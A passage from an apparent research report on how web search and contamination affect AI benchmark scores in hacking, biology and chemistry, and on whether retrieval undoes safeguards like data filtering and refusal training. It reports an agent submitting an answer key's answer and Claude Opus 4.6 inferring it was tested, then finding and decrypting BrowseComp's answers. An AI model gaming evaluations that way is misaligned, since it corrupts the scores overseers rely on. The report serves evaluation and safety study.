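OpenAI concluded that browsing might not be meaningfully improving the model's hacking ability and that most of the apparent gain was contamination. In the 12-attempt figures, browsing raised scores most at the collegiate level, by 36 points. But OpenAI found many runs in which the model had taken crucial steps or the whole flag from a write-up of the same exercise. After it removed those runs, the single-attempt success rate with browsing was within the margin of error of the rate without.

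Allowing 12 attempts probably made the problem worse, because finding the flag online once was enough to pass. If a model found the flag online in one run out of ten and never solved the exercise any other way, it would have a 72% chance of at least one success in 12 attempts.

Some runs were hard to classify. A model might come across part of a write-up, or the exercise's source code, without looking for the solution. It might also look for the solution and find only write-ups of other exercises, which OpenAI did not regard as contamination.

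The result doesn't carry over directly to biology. A flag is useful only in one exercise, so a reader learns very little from a page that reveals it. But the answer to a laboratory troubleshooting question is often a general fact about a technique, and a page that explains it would also help someone working in a lab. OpenAI drew this distinction for a set of unpublished virology questions, attributing the benefit of browsing to useful information online.

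### What discarding runs does to the estimate

Correcting a score by removing the contaminated runs can introduce a new error, because the remaining runs may not be typical. If a model looks for a write-up mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs are the ones that were going well, and the corrected score is too high. The corrected score could also be too low if the easiest and most popular exercises have the most write-ups, since mainly the hard exercises would remain.

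Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and would succeed in 40 if there were no leaks. In 30 of the 100, it finds the answer online and succeeds. The table (with invented figures) shows how the result depends on which 30 attempts those are.

| Where the leaks fall | Leaked attempts that would have succeeded anyway | Raw score | Leaked attempts discarded | Leaked attempts marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
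| At random | 12 of 30 | 58% | 40% | 28% |
| Mostly where the model is stuck | 3 of 30 | 67% | 53% | 37% |
| Mostly on easy exercises | 24 of 30 | 46% | 23% | 16% |

The true score is 40% in every row. Discarding the leaked attempts gives that score only when the leaks occur at random, and marking them wrong gives a score that is too low in all three rows.

If deep research searched for write-ups mostly when it was stuck, its filtered scores are still too high, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. If the leaks were concentrated on easy exercises, browsing may have helped a little. The filtered score also isn't fully comparable with the no-browsing score, because only the filtered score gives less weight to exercises with many leaks.

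Rerunning the affected questions with the leaks blocked avoids most of this guesswork. Anthropic did this when it corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts on the web. An improved detector had flagged 11 answers from a version of the system that used several agents, and 8 of them were still correct on the second run. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 5 out of 11 right when its flagged questions were rerun. Marking all 22 answers wrong would therefore have been too harsh. But both models did worse on these questions than on the whole benchmark, where they scored about 87% and 82%, so discarding the questions would probably have been slightly too generous. The samples are small, and the correction made little practical difference, lowering Opus's score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

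### How much leaked answers add

Han and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, tested three Perplexity search agents on three public benchmarks and checked the agents' sources for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets. The agents found such copies for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, and 2% to 4% on GPQA, which asks graduate-level science questions. In one run, an agent compared the answer key with its own result and submitted the key's answer.

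When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the contaminated questions fell by about 15%. Because there were so few of these questions, that drop would lower the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by roughly half a point at most. Turning on search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's deep research agent on the same benchmark, so copies of the questions on Hugging Face explain very little of what that agent gained from search.

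Copied answers on other sites may explain more of the gain from search. Han and colleagues also restricted the search to pages published before each benchmark came out, which can't have copied it. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell but stayed well above the scores without search, which suggests that much of the gain was legitimate. However, the date filter relies on incomplete information about when pages appeared. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) judges such filters inadequate for testing forecasts of past events and recommends frozen, time-stamped copies of the web.

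The six medical benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used are closer to biology. Their main subject was Tongyi Deep Research, a search agent from Alibaba. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, it retrieved pages containing both the question and the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Just before it found such a page, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time. One step later, it was right 79% of the time. (The first figure is a little unfair to the agent, because steps with no provisional answer counted as wrong.)

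Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on 149 biological, chemical and medical questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Leaked answers alone probably added less than that. The agent found explicit answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score, while search as a whole added 9 points. The 4% seems to come from comparing the full score with the score on questions whose search results contained no suspicious web addresses. Wang and colleagues accept that such an address doesn't show that the agent benefited. Their detector missed some leaks, though, so more than 3 answers may have leaked.

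Widespread leaks don't always raise a score much either. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions. But it already answered 97% correctly without search, so its score with search was only slightly higher, at 99%.

### A model that identified its test

In these studies, agents mostly came across leaked answers while researching a question. In 2026, Anthropic described two cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 instead inferred that it was taking a test, worked out that the test was BrowseComp, and then found and decrypted the answer key (quoted in *LLM subverts evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic knew of no earlier documented case of this.

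The answers were encrypted, but according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, publicly accessible code contained the means of decrypting them. Such encryption stops a search engine from displaying an answer by accident, but it is little obstacle to a model that can write and run programs. Contamination can also make a score hard to interpret. Here, finding and decrypting the answer key took considerable skill at research and programming, which the score was not supposed to measure.

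### Comparing the remedies

No remedy stops every leak, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies contamination by which remedy fails to stop it. Unpublished questions give the strongest protection. OpenAI treats a test as free of contamination if its own staff or a contractor wrote it and nobody has published it. But outsiders can't check unpublished questions or repeat the test, and the questions can still leak. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the job-interview questions it uses to test models may have leaked. People can exploit leaks too, as participants in one uplift trial did when they found test questions online.

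A search-resistant question is written so that web search alone seldom yields the answer. An unpublished question may not meet that standard, because a model may still answer it by finding the right paper. Testers studying search would want to observe this legitimate use of it. Search-resistant questions remove much of that help along with the leaks, so they are better for measuring what a model can work out than what search adds.

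Blocking websites takes less work and lets testers keep using public benchmarks. But testers can only block the sites they know about, and blocking a large site may also remove material that the model could legitimately use. Limiting the model to a curated collection doesn't guarantee that answers won't leak either. Wang and colleagues found no leaks when an agent called Valyu, which seems to search sources such as PubMed, answered 100 medical exam questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on a benchmark written from PubMed abstracts.

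Classifiers that flag contaminated runs can catch pages nobody thought to block, but they need a full record of the run. Wang and colleagues complain that commercial systems typically return only a summary and a list of links. Their detector used a language model to judge whether a page gave away the answer. On one benchmark, it caught 83% of the leaks identified by human labelers and raised no false alarms.

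The number of questions flagged as leaked also depends heavily on the flagging rule. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The correct answer appeared in the results for 25.3% of the questions. When the results also had to share enough of the question's wording, the figure dropped to 13.8%. The stricter rule is probably better at excluding coincidences, since a one-word answer can appear on almost any page about the subject, but it will miss leaks that paraphrase the question.

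OpenAI plans to combine these remedies. It is building classifiers and blocking sites for tests that are already exposed, and writing new, unpublished tests to serve as the trusted standard. For a safety decision, it seems right to prefer the unpublished tests, and to re-run a test wherever a classifier finds a leak.

### Scores that come out too low

Switching search off removes the problem but can create the opposite error. If customers get a model that browses, a closed-book test measures a weaker system than the one they use. The size of this error is hard to predict. In tests by Han and colleagues, search made almost no difference on GPQA but a very large one on Humanity's Last Exam.

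A test with a poor search tool can also understate what the model could do with a good one. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, and suspected that several of their search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. That limitation protects the test from some leaks, but it may also cause the tool to miss useful pages. Someone misusing the model could connect it to a better tool. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that such improvements, including training a model to use tools, can each raise its benchmark scores enough to rival those of a much larger model.

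Uneven effort can also distort the comparison. In the hacking tests, OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools of its helpful-only model, a research version without refusal training, to improve its results without browsing, and did not do the same for the browsing condition. This was a reasonable way to look for the model's best closed-book performance, but it makes the effect of search look smaller than it would with equal effort in both conditions.

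Even so, a flawed score can be good enough for a decision. Leaks push a score up, so if a model stays below a danger threshold with its contaminated runs included, the leaks can't have changed the result. OpenAI reasoned this way about deep research, which fell short of the High level for hacking even on the most generous count. That conclusion still assumes the search tools were good. A closed-book score above the threshold is a warning by itself, because the model can't have looked up the answers during the test. If only the score with search crosses the threshold, the testers need to know which pages made the difference.

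### What developers disclose about tools

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers much of the information a reader would need. It has 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, and a report can receive a full point, half a point or nothing on each. To earn the half point for elicitation, a developer must state whether the model had tools such as web search, and briefly describe the prompts, the way it sampled answers and any supporting software. The full point requires much more detail, including limits on time or text length. Developers may withhold sensitive details if they share them with an independent body that vouches for them in the report.

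To get full credit on the criterion about varying test conditions, such as access to tools, a developer must report the figures or explain why it has none. A developer that tested only with search could therefore get full credit by saying so and giving its reason.

The standard has a gap on contamination. As summarised in its checklist, none of its 28 criteria covers whether the test's answers were online or whether anyone checked the pages the model opened. A report must name any public benchmark it uses, so an informed reader could suspect a leak but could not tell how much it affected the scores.

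McCaslin and colleagues proposed the standard because model reports frequently omitted basic details of method. OpenAI's deep research card, which came out several months earlier, gives results with and without browsing for several biology tests and identifies which tests had published questions. It is vaguer about elicitation, mentioning custom prompting and supporting software "where relevant" but not giving the prompts or any browsing limits for the biology tests. On these criteria, it would probably earn full credit for varying access to search and half credit for elicitation.

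Anthropic's corrections to the Opus and Sonnet cards go further than the standard does on contamination, since they give the number of flagged answers, how the company treated them and how much the score changed. But the corrections concern BrowseComp, a general test of web research. The same details would be more valuable beside a biology or chemistry score close to a safety threshold.

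## What search adds on biology and chemistry benchmarks

In February 2025, OpenAI's deep research model scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher with browsing than without it on four biology benchmarks. That is a small gain for a product built to read the web, and any leaked answers would have inflated it. Search may add little in biology, but the figures also depend on what these benchmarks ask and how much of it the model had already learned in training.

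### The paired scores

The table lists models that testers ran with and without search. The deep research scores are for the version with safety training, and the last row comes from the contamination study by Wang and colleagues.

| Model and date | Benchmark | Without search | With search | Gain in points | Were the answers online? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | WMDP biology, 1,520 multiple-choice questions | 87% | 90% | 3 | Yes, the benchmark is public |
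| Deep research, February 2025 | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 68% | 72% | 4 | No, it is unpublished |
| Deep research, February 2025 | BioLP-Bench, 800 questions on 11 laboratory protocols | Not in the text | Not in the text | 2 | Yes, the benchmark is public |
| Deep research, February 2025 | ProtocolQA, 108 questions with written answers | 27% | 28% | 1 | Possibly, since the original version is public |
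| Deep research, February 2025 | Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | Not in the text | 55% | Positive, size not in the text | No, it is unpublished |
| ChatGPT agent tests, July 2025 | Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Not in the text | Not in the text | "Some uplift" | No, it is unpublished |
| Tongyi Deep Research, 2026 | 149 biology, chemistry and medicine questions from Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | 9 | The agent found explicit answers to 3 |

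OpenAI's description of its tacit knowledge test results is inconsistent. It gives scores of 68% with browsing and 72% without, but then reports a 4% uplift from browsing. In the table, we assume the two scores were swapped, because OpenAI again saw a gain from browsing on the same test in July.

On BioLP-Bench, the highest scores came from the safety-trained model with browsing and the helpful-only research version without it. If OpenAI also ran the research version with browsing, search did not improve that version's score.

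On the virology questions, the research version scored 62% with browsing, 7 points more than the safety-trained one. OpenAI says browsing helped find useful information, but the only gain it quantifies is 21 points over GPT-4o. GPT-4o is an older model, so that gain reflects every difference between the two models, including search.

### Chance, refusals and corrections

On ProtocolQA, the 1-point gain is about one question out of 108. Suppose search turned ten wrong answers into right ones and nine right answers into wrong ones. The score would rise by one question, but the margin of error on that gain would be about 8 points either way, so the result is compatible with search helping moderately or doing some harm. OpenAI's confidence intervals wouldn't be enough to determine which, because by default they reflect only the variation between repeated attempts at the same questions. The company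 warns that they can be too narrow for very small datasets.

The 3-point gain on WMDP biology is much less likely to be due to chance. It represents roughly 46 questions, and the margin of error is about 2.3 points even if we treat the two runs as separate samples. Contamination is the bigger worry, since the questions and answers are public. OpenAI accepted that the model might have found discussions of the benchmark, but saw no major gain from browsing.

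Refusals can hide a gain from search, because comparing scores with and without browsing is uninformative if the model refuses either way. OpenAI also has a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Without browsing, the research version of deep research scored above 20% on every stage, while the safety-trained models reliably refused and scored zero on the physical steps. Refusals probably mattered little on WMDP biology, where both versions scored 90% with browsing, or on ProtocolQA, where the safety-trained version had the highest scores. They may account for some of the 7-point gap on the virology questions.

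Later corrections to a score can be as large as the effect of search being studied. OpenAI originally reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median of 42% for 19 scientists with PhDs. A reader could have concluded that o3 with search had caught up with a typical expert at this task. By July 2025, OpenAI had done more to remove contamination and had lowered o3's score, and in that month's system card every model scored below the median expert.

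### Questions written to resist search

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the best-known attempt to write biology questions that a search engine can't answer. It has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, many of which include images. Experts with internet access averaged only 22.1%, the figure that Ho and Berg cite. Some of the knowledge involved is tacit, so it may not be written down on any web page. When a question depends on a photograph, the searcher has to describe the problem it shows before they can search for it.

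The internet may have helped the experts even though their average was low. Measuring how much it helped would require a matched group of experts answering without it.

The experts' 22.1% is also not comparable with deep research's 55% or 62%. OpenAI's 350 virology questions came from SecureBio too, but OpenAI used a format with a single correct choice, on which the average human baseline was 40%. SecureBio's multiple-response format requires selecting all the correct answers. This difference explains why a much newer model can appear to do worse than deep research. A pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which SecureBio tested in April 2026, scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than every expert who had taken the test.

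Two results from July 2025 suggest that search does little for the hardest of these questions. ChatGPT agent, with browsing on, scored no higher than earlier models on OpenAI's virology set. SecureBio also gave it 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong and 10 control questions. Like o3, it answered the controls and failed the hard ones. Both results compare different models rather than one model with and without search, so they don't contradict OpenAI's finding that browsing helped its deep research model on virology. SecureBio's sample is also small. Even if the agent failed all 15 hard questions, its true success rate on such questions could be as high as 18%.

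The Biothreat Benchmark project explicitly aimed for questions that ordinary search tools could not answer, so that a good answer would be evidence of an advantage over search. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, explain this aim and complain that existing benchmarks check whether a model is right but ignore whether it does better than traditional information sources. Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, describe how the team generated the questions, which included filling in a particular bacterium in each one and checking whether it would reveal an advantage over search. The final set has 1,010 questions.

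In a pilot, the project put the questions to an unnamed open-source model and had 15 experts rate 942 of its responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. These ratings don't measure how the responses compare with search engine results for the same questions, so the claim about search depends on the earlier check.

That check may not cover every use of the benchmark. The project also supplies a version in which users can insert any bacterium, and part of the pilot assigned bacteria to questions at random. Ackerman and colleagues point out that the amount of public information varies greatly between organisms. A question that search can't answer for one bacterium may therefore be easy to answer for another. The web also changes, so someone would need to repeat the check periodically.

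Even a reliable check of this kind would not show that browsing gives a model no advantage, because a long search may turn up an answer that an ordinary search misses.

OpenAI has built its own search-resistant test, TroubleshootingBench, which has 156 questions about 52 protocols. It appears in the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biological research that OpenAI offers only to approved organisations. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used, and had to significantly change at least several steps of any that came from a publication. They then introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed result. The card also includes ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published procedures. It would be useful to run both tests with and without search. If search raised the model's score only on ProtocolQA, the likely reason would be that its procedures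 are published.

### Tests in which finding things is part of the task

Other biology tests treat retrieval as one of the skills they measure. The clearest gain so far comes from World-Class Biology, a set of 96 SecureBio questions about knowledge that only a few specialists have. The ten literature-search questions on which ChatGPT agent beat o3 came from this set. An answer might appear in a single publication or have to be assembled from a specific group of papers. Both these questions and the hard VCT questions were difficult for o3, but the agent failed on the VCT ones. The obvious difference is that the World-Class Biology answers had been published, while VCT was meant to use unpublished answers.

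ABLE, another SecureBio test, gives the model web search in all nine of its tasks, which follow a protein-design project from planning to the choice of final candidates. In one task, the model must find a good three-dimensional structure of a protein complex in a public database and give the structure's identifier. Without search, this task would test whether the model had memorised the identifier. In tests like this, the score without search measures a different ability.

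The same is true of ReproBAIT, in which the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific paper that describes it. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance. The supplied paper defines the task, so a closed-book version would make no sense.

LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, has multiple-choice questions on protocols, DNA and protein sequences, figures from papers and the use of research tools. There is no reason to expect search to help equally with all of them. A model that misreads a graph needs better vision, and one that makes mistakes with a long sequence would probably gain more from being able to run code. A single number for the effect of search on all of LAB-Bench would average over these differences.

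*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that models do well on research tasks because they have search. The benchmark has three tasks: designing DNA fragments for assembly, programming a laboratory robot, and solving a dual-use problem in DNA design. Models could search the web in the robot and dual-use tasks but not in fragment design. Claude Opus 4.6 still got a perfect score on fragment design. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores on the robot task. Models did worst on the dual-use task, even though they could search.

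Liu and colleagues attribute this pattern to what was already in the literature. Methods for the first two tasks are widely available, but nobody had published a protocol for the dual-use task, so search had no ready-made method to find. If this explanation is right, a model learns well-documented methods in training and then finds them again through search, so the search may be redundant. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the three tasks also differ in difficulty and other ways, and nobody reran the same task without search.

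### Testing in 2026

Scores from 2026 are generally much higher than deep research's, but several of the reports leave the role of search unclear. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's scores on four sets of questions without stating whether the model could search during the tests. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) also reports scores without stating whether the model could search.

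| Tests | Was search on? | Comparison with search off |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench, several models | In two of the three tasks | None |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5, four question sets | Not stated | None |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.5, ABLE | Yes, in all nine tasks | None |
| SecureBio on GPT-5.6 Sol, question sets | Not stated in its summary | None, but it gives scores without OpenAI's Codex software |
| OpenAI on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Mentioned for one protein-binding test | None in the text |
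| Amazon on Nova 2.0 Lite | Not stated | None |

The GPT-5.6 Sol report comes closest to a paired result. Codex is OpenAI's harness, the software that runs its models as agents. Without it, the model scored about 54% on the VCT, 60% on a test of general molecular biology and 68% on World-Class Biology. The main World-Class Biology result, with Codex, was also 68%. The equal scores don't show whether search helps on that benchmark, because the summary doesn't state whether either version could search, and a harness also affects how a model plans, runs code and manages long tasks.

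Readers also can't work out the effect of search by comparing different reports. SecureBio's April report gives 53.2% on World-Class Biology for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. Its later report puts GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies roughly 59% for GPT-5.5. The difference of about 6 points, which might come from a different version of the model or different software, is larger than any of deep research's measured gains from search.

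Developers may now have less reason to run paired tests. OpenAI treated GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5.6 August Update* gives two more models the same classification. A few points from search could have changed whether a developer classified a model as High. For a model already treated as High, those points would affect the classification only near the next threshold, Critical. They would still matter to anyone trying to work out whether restricting search would make a model safer.

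Refusals are also making agent tests harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 refused most attempts at most of the ABLE tasks, and SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. A paired test on ABLE would need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Otherwise, a change in the refusal rate could look like an effect of search.

### Chemistry

There is little evidence on chemistry. OpenAI ran the chemistry questions from WMDP on deep research but left the results out of its system card, so chemistry has no published equivalent of the most informative paired scores in biology. OpenAI uses biological tests as the indicator for both fields, so it has little incentive to publish chemistry results.

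Amazon reports that Nova 2.0 Lite got 71% on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, compared with 66% for Nova Premier and 63% for Nova 1.0 Pro, two earlier Amazon models. On WMDP's biology questions, it scored about 82%, the same as Nova 1.0 Pro. The lower chemistry score leaves more room for search to help, but Krishna and colleagues don't compare scores with and without search. They also tested the model on images of 105 chemicals. That test gives credit for accurate answers about safe substances and refusals about dangerous ones, so even a comparison with and without search would reflect both knowledge and caution.

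Two of the contamination studies included some chemistry, but neither result is specific to it. Wang and colleagues' 9-point gain covers biology, chemistry and medicine together. Han and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no effect from search on GPQA, which also includes chemistry questions.

The biology results may not carry over to chemistry. Search could help more in chemistry because much chemical information consists of measured properties of particular substances, which are tedious to memorise and easy to look up in a database. But models may already know the common substances well, and a list of properties wouldn't explain why a reaction had failed. Running WMDP's chemistry questions with and without search would take few resources and give a first indication. With only 408 questions, though, a gain of less than about 6 points could be hard to distinguish from chance unless the testers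 analysed the results question by question.

### Which questions gain from search

A small gain can mean that search rarely helped or that there was little left for it to fix. Call the score without search *p*, the share of wrong answers that search corrects *f*, and the share of right answers that it spoils *b*. Then:

Search effect on the model = *f* × (1 − *p*) − *b* × *p*

OpenAI found that search raised deep research's score on WMDP biology by about 3 points, from 87%. OpenAI doesn't publish the shares of answers that search corrected or spoiled, but the gain would be about this size if, for example, search corrected 30% of the wrong answers and spoiled 1% of the right ones (0.30 × 13 − 0.01 × 87 ≈ 3). Search can spoil an answer when the model misreads what it finds. SecureBio's experts caught GPT-5.5 making claims that the papers it cited did not support, and the model did not correct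 them until an expert pointed out the error.

Dividing each gain by the errors that were available to fix changes the picture considerably:

| Deep research on | Wrong without search | Gain from search | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 13% | 3 points | 23% |
| Tacit knowledge | 32% | 4 points | 13% |
| ProtocolQA | 73% | 1 point | 1% |

The percentages are rough because OpenAI rounds its scores, and the ProtocolQA result could easily be chance. Still, the order makes sense given the kinds of questions on each test. The student separating spinach pigments might want to know which pigment travels furthest in a given solvent, which is a fact they can look up. Ho and Berg describe WMDP's questions as similarly textbook-like. Search removed nearly a quarter of the errors on them, although some of that reduction may be due to contamination.

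A ProtocolQA-style question about her experiment would give her a faulty procedure, perhaps one that places the spot of extract below the surface of the solvent, and report that the plate came out blank. A model could find a correct version online and compare the two. Ho and Berg make the related criticism that a real attacker could also read the correct protocol. So it is surprising that search helped so little. The model may not have looked for the original, or it may have found several versions with harmless differences. It would then still have had to reason about the experiment to work out which difference caused the failure.

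The 4-point gain on tacit knowledge is surprising in the other direction, because the answers were meant to be known only to people who had tried the procedure or knew others in the field. If the gain is real, some of this knowledge is on the web, or the model inferred it from related pages. The multiple-choice format makes such inference easier, since a page that rules out two options improves the odds of a correct guess without containing the answer.

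Search seems to help least with problems that have no published solution. OpenAI asked experts from Signature Science, a security research organisation, to test whether ChatGPT agent could help design new biological threats. They found that it could synthesise the published literature effectively but was not significantly better than existing resources at producing designs that were new, feasible and dangerous. That matches the weak results on ABC-Bench's undocumented task.

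Search should therefore help most when the answer is in print but too obscure for the model to have learned reliably. The literature questions in World-Class Biology fit that description, as do some of the expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where Tongyi's agent gained 9 points. The answers to WMDP's textbook questions are in print but not obscure. Of the four tests on which deep research made small gains, three covered either mostly textbook knowledge or diagnosing faults in published procedures, and the fourth was meant to cover knowledge that isn't written down. None focused on obscure published findings, so the 1-to-4-point range probably understates how much search helps with those.

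## Whether retrieval undoes safeguards built into a model

Search seems to help most when an answer has been published but the model hasn't learned it. Developers deliberately create this situation for a whole field when they remove hazardous biology from a model's training data. The model can't reveal what it hasn't learned, but a search tool might retrieve the same papers the developers removed.

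### Keeping hazardous biology out of training

Developers usually add safeguards after a model's initial training, by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. The knowledge stays in the model, and anyone who can download the weights can train the refusals away, often within a few hundred steps. Developers can also filter the relevant documents out of the data before training starts, so an attacker would have to teach the model the subject from scratch.

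In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 6.9-billion-parameter models that they trained themselves. Their filter flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from about 15,000 papers on biology relevant to biological threats. The strong filter deletes every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. The weak filter does the same to the main set, but in a short final phase of training, which contains more scientific text, a second model reads the flagged documents and restores nearly half of them as harmless. In a check on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the target papers, but about half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

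The table gives closed-book scores. The first three rows use the WMDP biology questions, on which guessing would score 25%.

| Closed-book test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| Multiple choice, easily guessed questions removed | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others | 36% | 24% | 27% |
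| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

On the third row, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their higher multiple-choice scores may partly reflect clues in the wording, since always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full set. Filtering did not visibly harm the models' general ability. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had.

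O'Brien and colleagues point out that several large developers mention filtering their data, but none explains precisely what it removed or how well this worked. OpenAI, for example, lists the removal of sensitive weapons-related content among the safeguards for its reasoning models, including deep research. Yet the research version of deep research could answer some of the long biorisk questions with browsing off. Either the filter missed a lot or those questions depend partly on ordinary biology that no developer would want to delete.

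### Giving the papers back

To test retrieval, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from a collection of threat-related papers. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered once closed-book and once open-book, with the abstract in its prompt. The filtered models did well open-book, as the unfiltered one did, so filtering had not stopped them from using information they were given.

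A second safeguard, circuit breaking, did better on this test. It is extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving its processing of other text alone. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. However, retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, while it did not weaken the effect of filtering.

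O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two safeguards. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either safeguard alone, but no model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the abstract. This is a serious gap for open-weight models, whose users can do both. The experiment was also limited by its models, which were small, weaker than other open models of their size and not trained for chat, and by its questions, which covered fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

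### What the documents supplied

Open-book scores like these can help separate the knowledge a model gained in training from the information it gets from documents. Suppose an unfiltered model scores 60 closed-book and 92 open-book, and a filtered one scores 30 closed-book (invented figures). If the filtered model reaches 90 open-book, the documents supplied nearly all the knowledge it lacked. If it reaches only 60, the unfiltered model must have used something it learned in training to interpret the documents.

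The *Deep Ignorance* result looks like the first case, which favours the view that a model with search mostly passes on information that is already public. The evidence is weaker than it seems because the test made the reading easy. If an abstract makes a question trivial for a non-expert, a model needs little more than reading comprehension to answer it. For example, someone who had never heard of chromatography could read that too much extract causes tailing and then answer a question about what causes it. Working out from three papers why a particular plate had smeared would take more background, and a filtered model might do much worse at it.

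The test also gave the model the right document. On the web, a model has to find it, and filtering may make that harder because it removes the documents that used the technical vocabulary. Like the student who searched for "green smear", a filtered model might not know the right term to search for. But it could pick up the term from the first pages it opened and search again, so the handicap might not last long. Its size could be measured by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same browser and the same obscure literature questions.

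O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that a model probably offers limited uplift when search restores its missing knowledge, since a person could use the search tool directly. This argument is less convincing when that person is a novice, and a model trained on filtered data can still give much of the same help with searching and reading.

### Filtering since *Deep Ignorance*

Another footnote suggests the weakness could be useful, because a company that hosts its own model could filter the training data and then connect a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to approved users. Training the missing material back in would be fairly cheap for the developer, though still expensive for an attacker. Either arrangement would protect little if the public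 version could open the same papers on the web.

Recent research has concentrated on making it harder to restore the missing knowledge by retraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering it out. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model that had only been through filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on text models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. It is still unknown whether this is also true of specialised biological models.

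These results concern what it takes to put knowledge back into the weights. They don't show what happens when a user puts it into the prompt, which needs no retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, makes the same point about safeguards applied in training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering works better against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, but cost and filtering errors make it difficult on the largest datasets.

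### Whether documents weaken refusals

Many commercial models have at least some of the dangerous knowledge and rely on refusals to withhold it. Retrieval can weaken refusals too, even when the documents are harmless. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. With the paragraphs, the share of unsafe answers rose markedly for eight of the models. It rose from 0.3% to 9.2% for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, but barely changed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

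Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of documents contained a harmful answer. When the set contained none, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time. An and colleagues found that models sometimes used harmless information for harmful purposes, or added their own knowledge despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the requests developers use to train models to refuse.

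In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated the possible causes by controlling the documents. They asked five small open models 346 harmful questions under four conditions and measured how often the models answered correctly.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents without it | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 26% | 75% | 9% | 2% |
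| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 41% | 4% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26% | 91% | 19% | 1% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10% | 41% | 13% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 16% | 83% | 17% | 2% |

Including the answer itself made by far the biggest difference. Related documents without it lowered the score for three models and raised it slightly for two. When Indira Saravanan and Fraser used automated judges to rate harmfulness instead of accuracy, the pattern was similar, except that related documents made Qwen clearly more harmful than it was with no documents.

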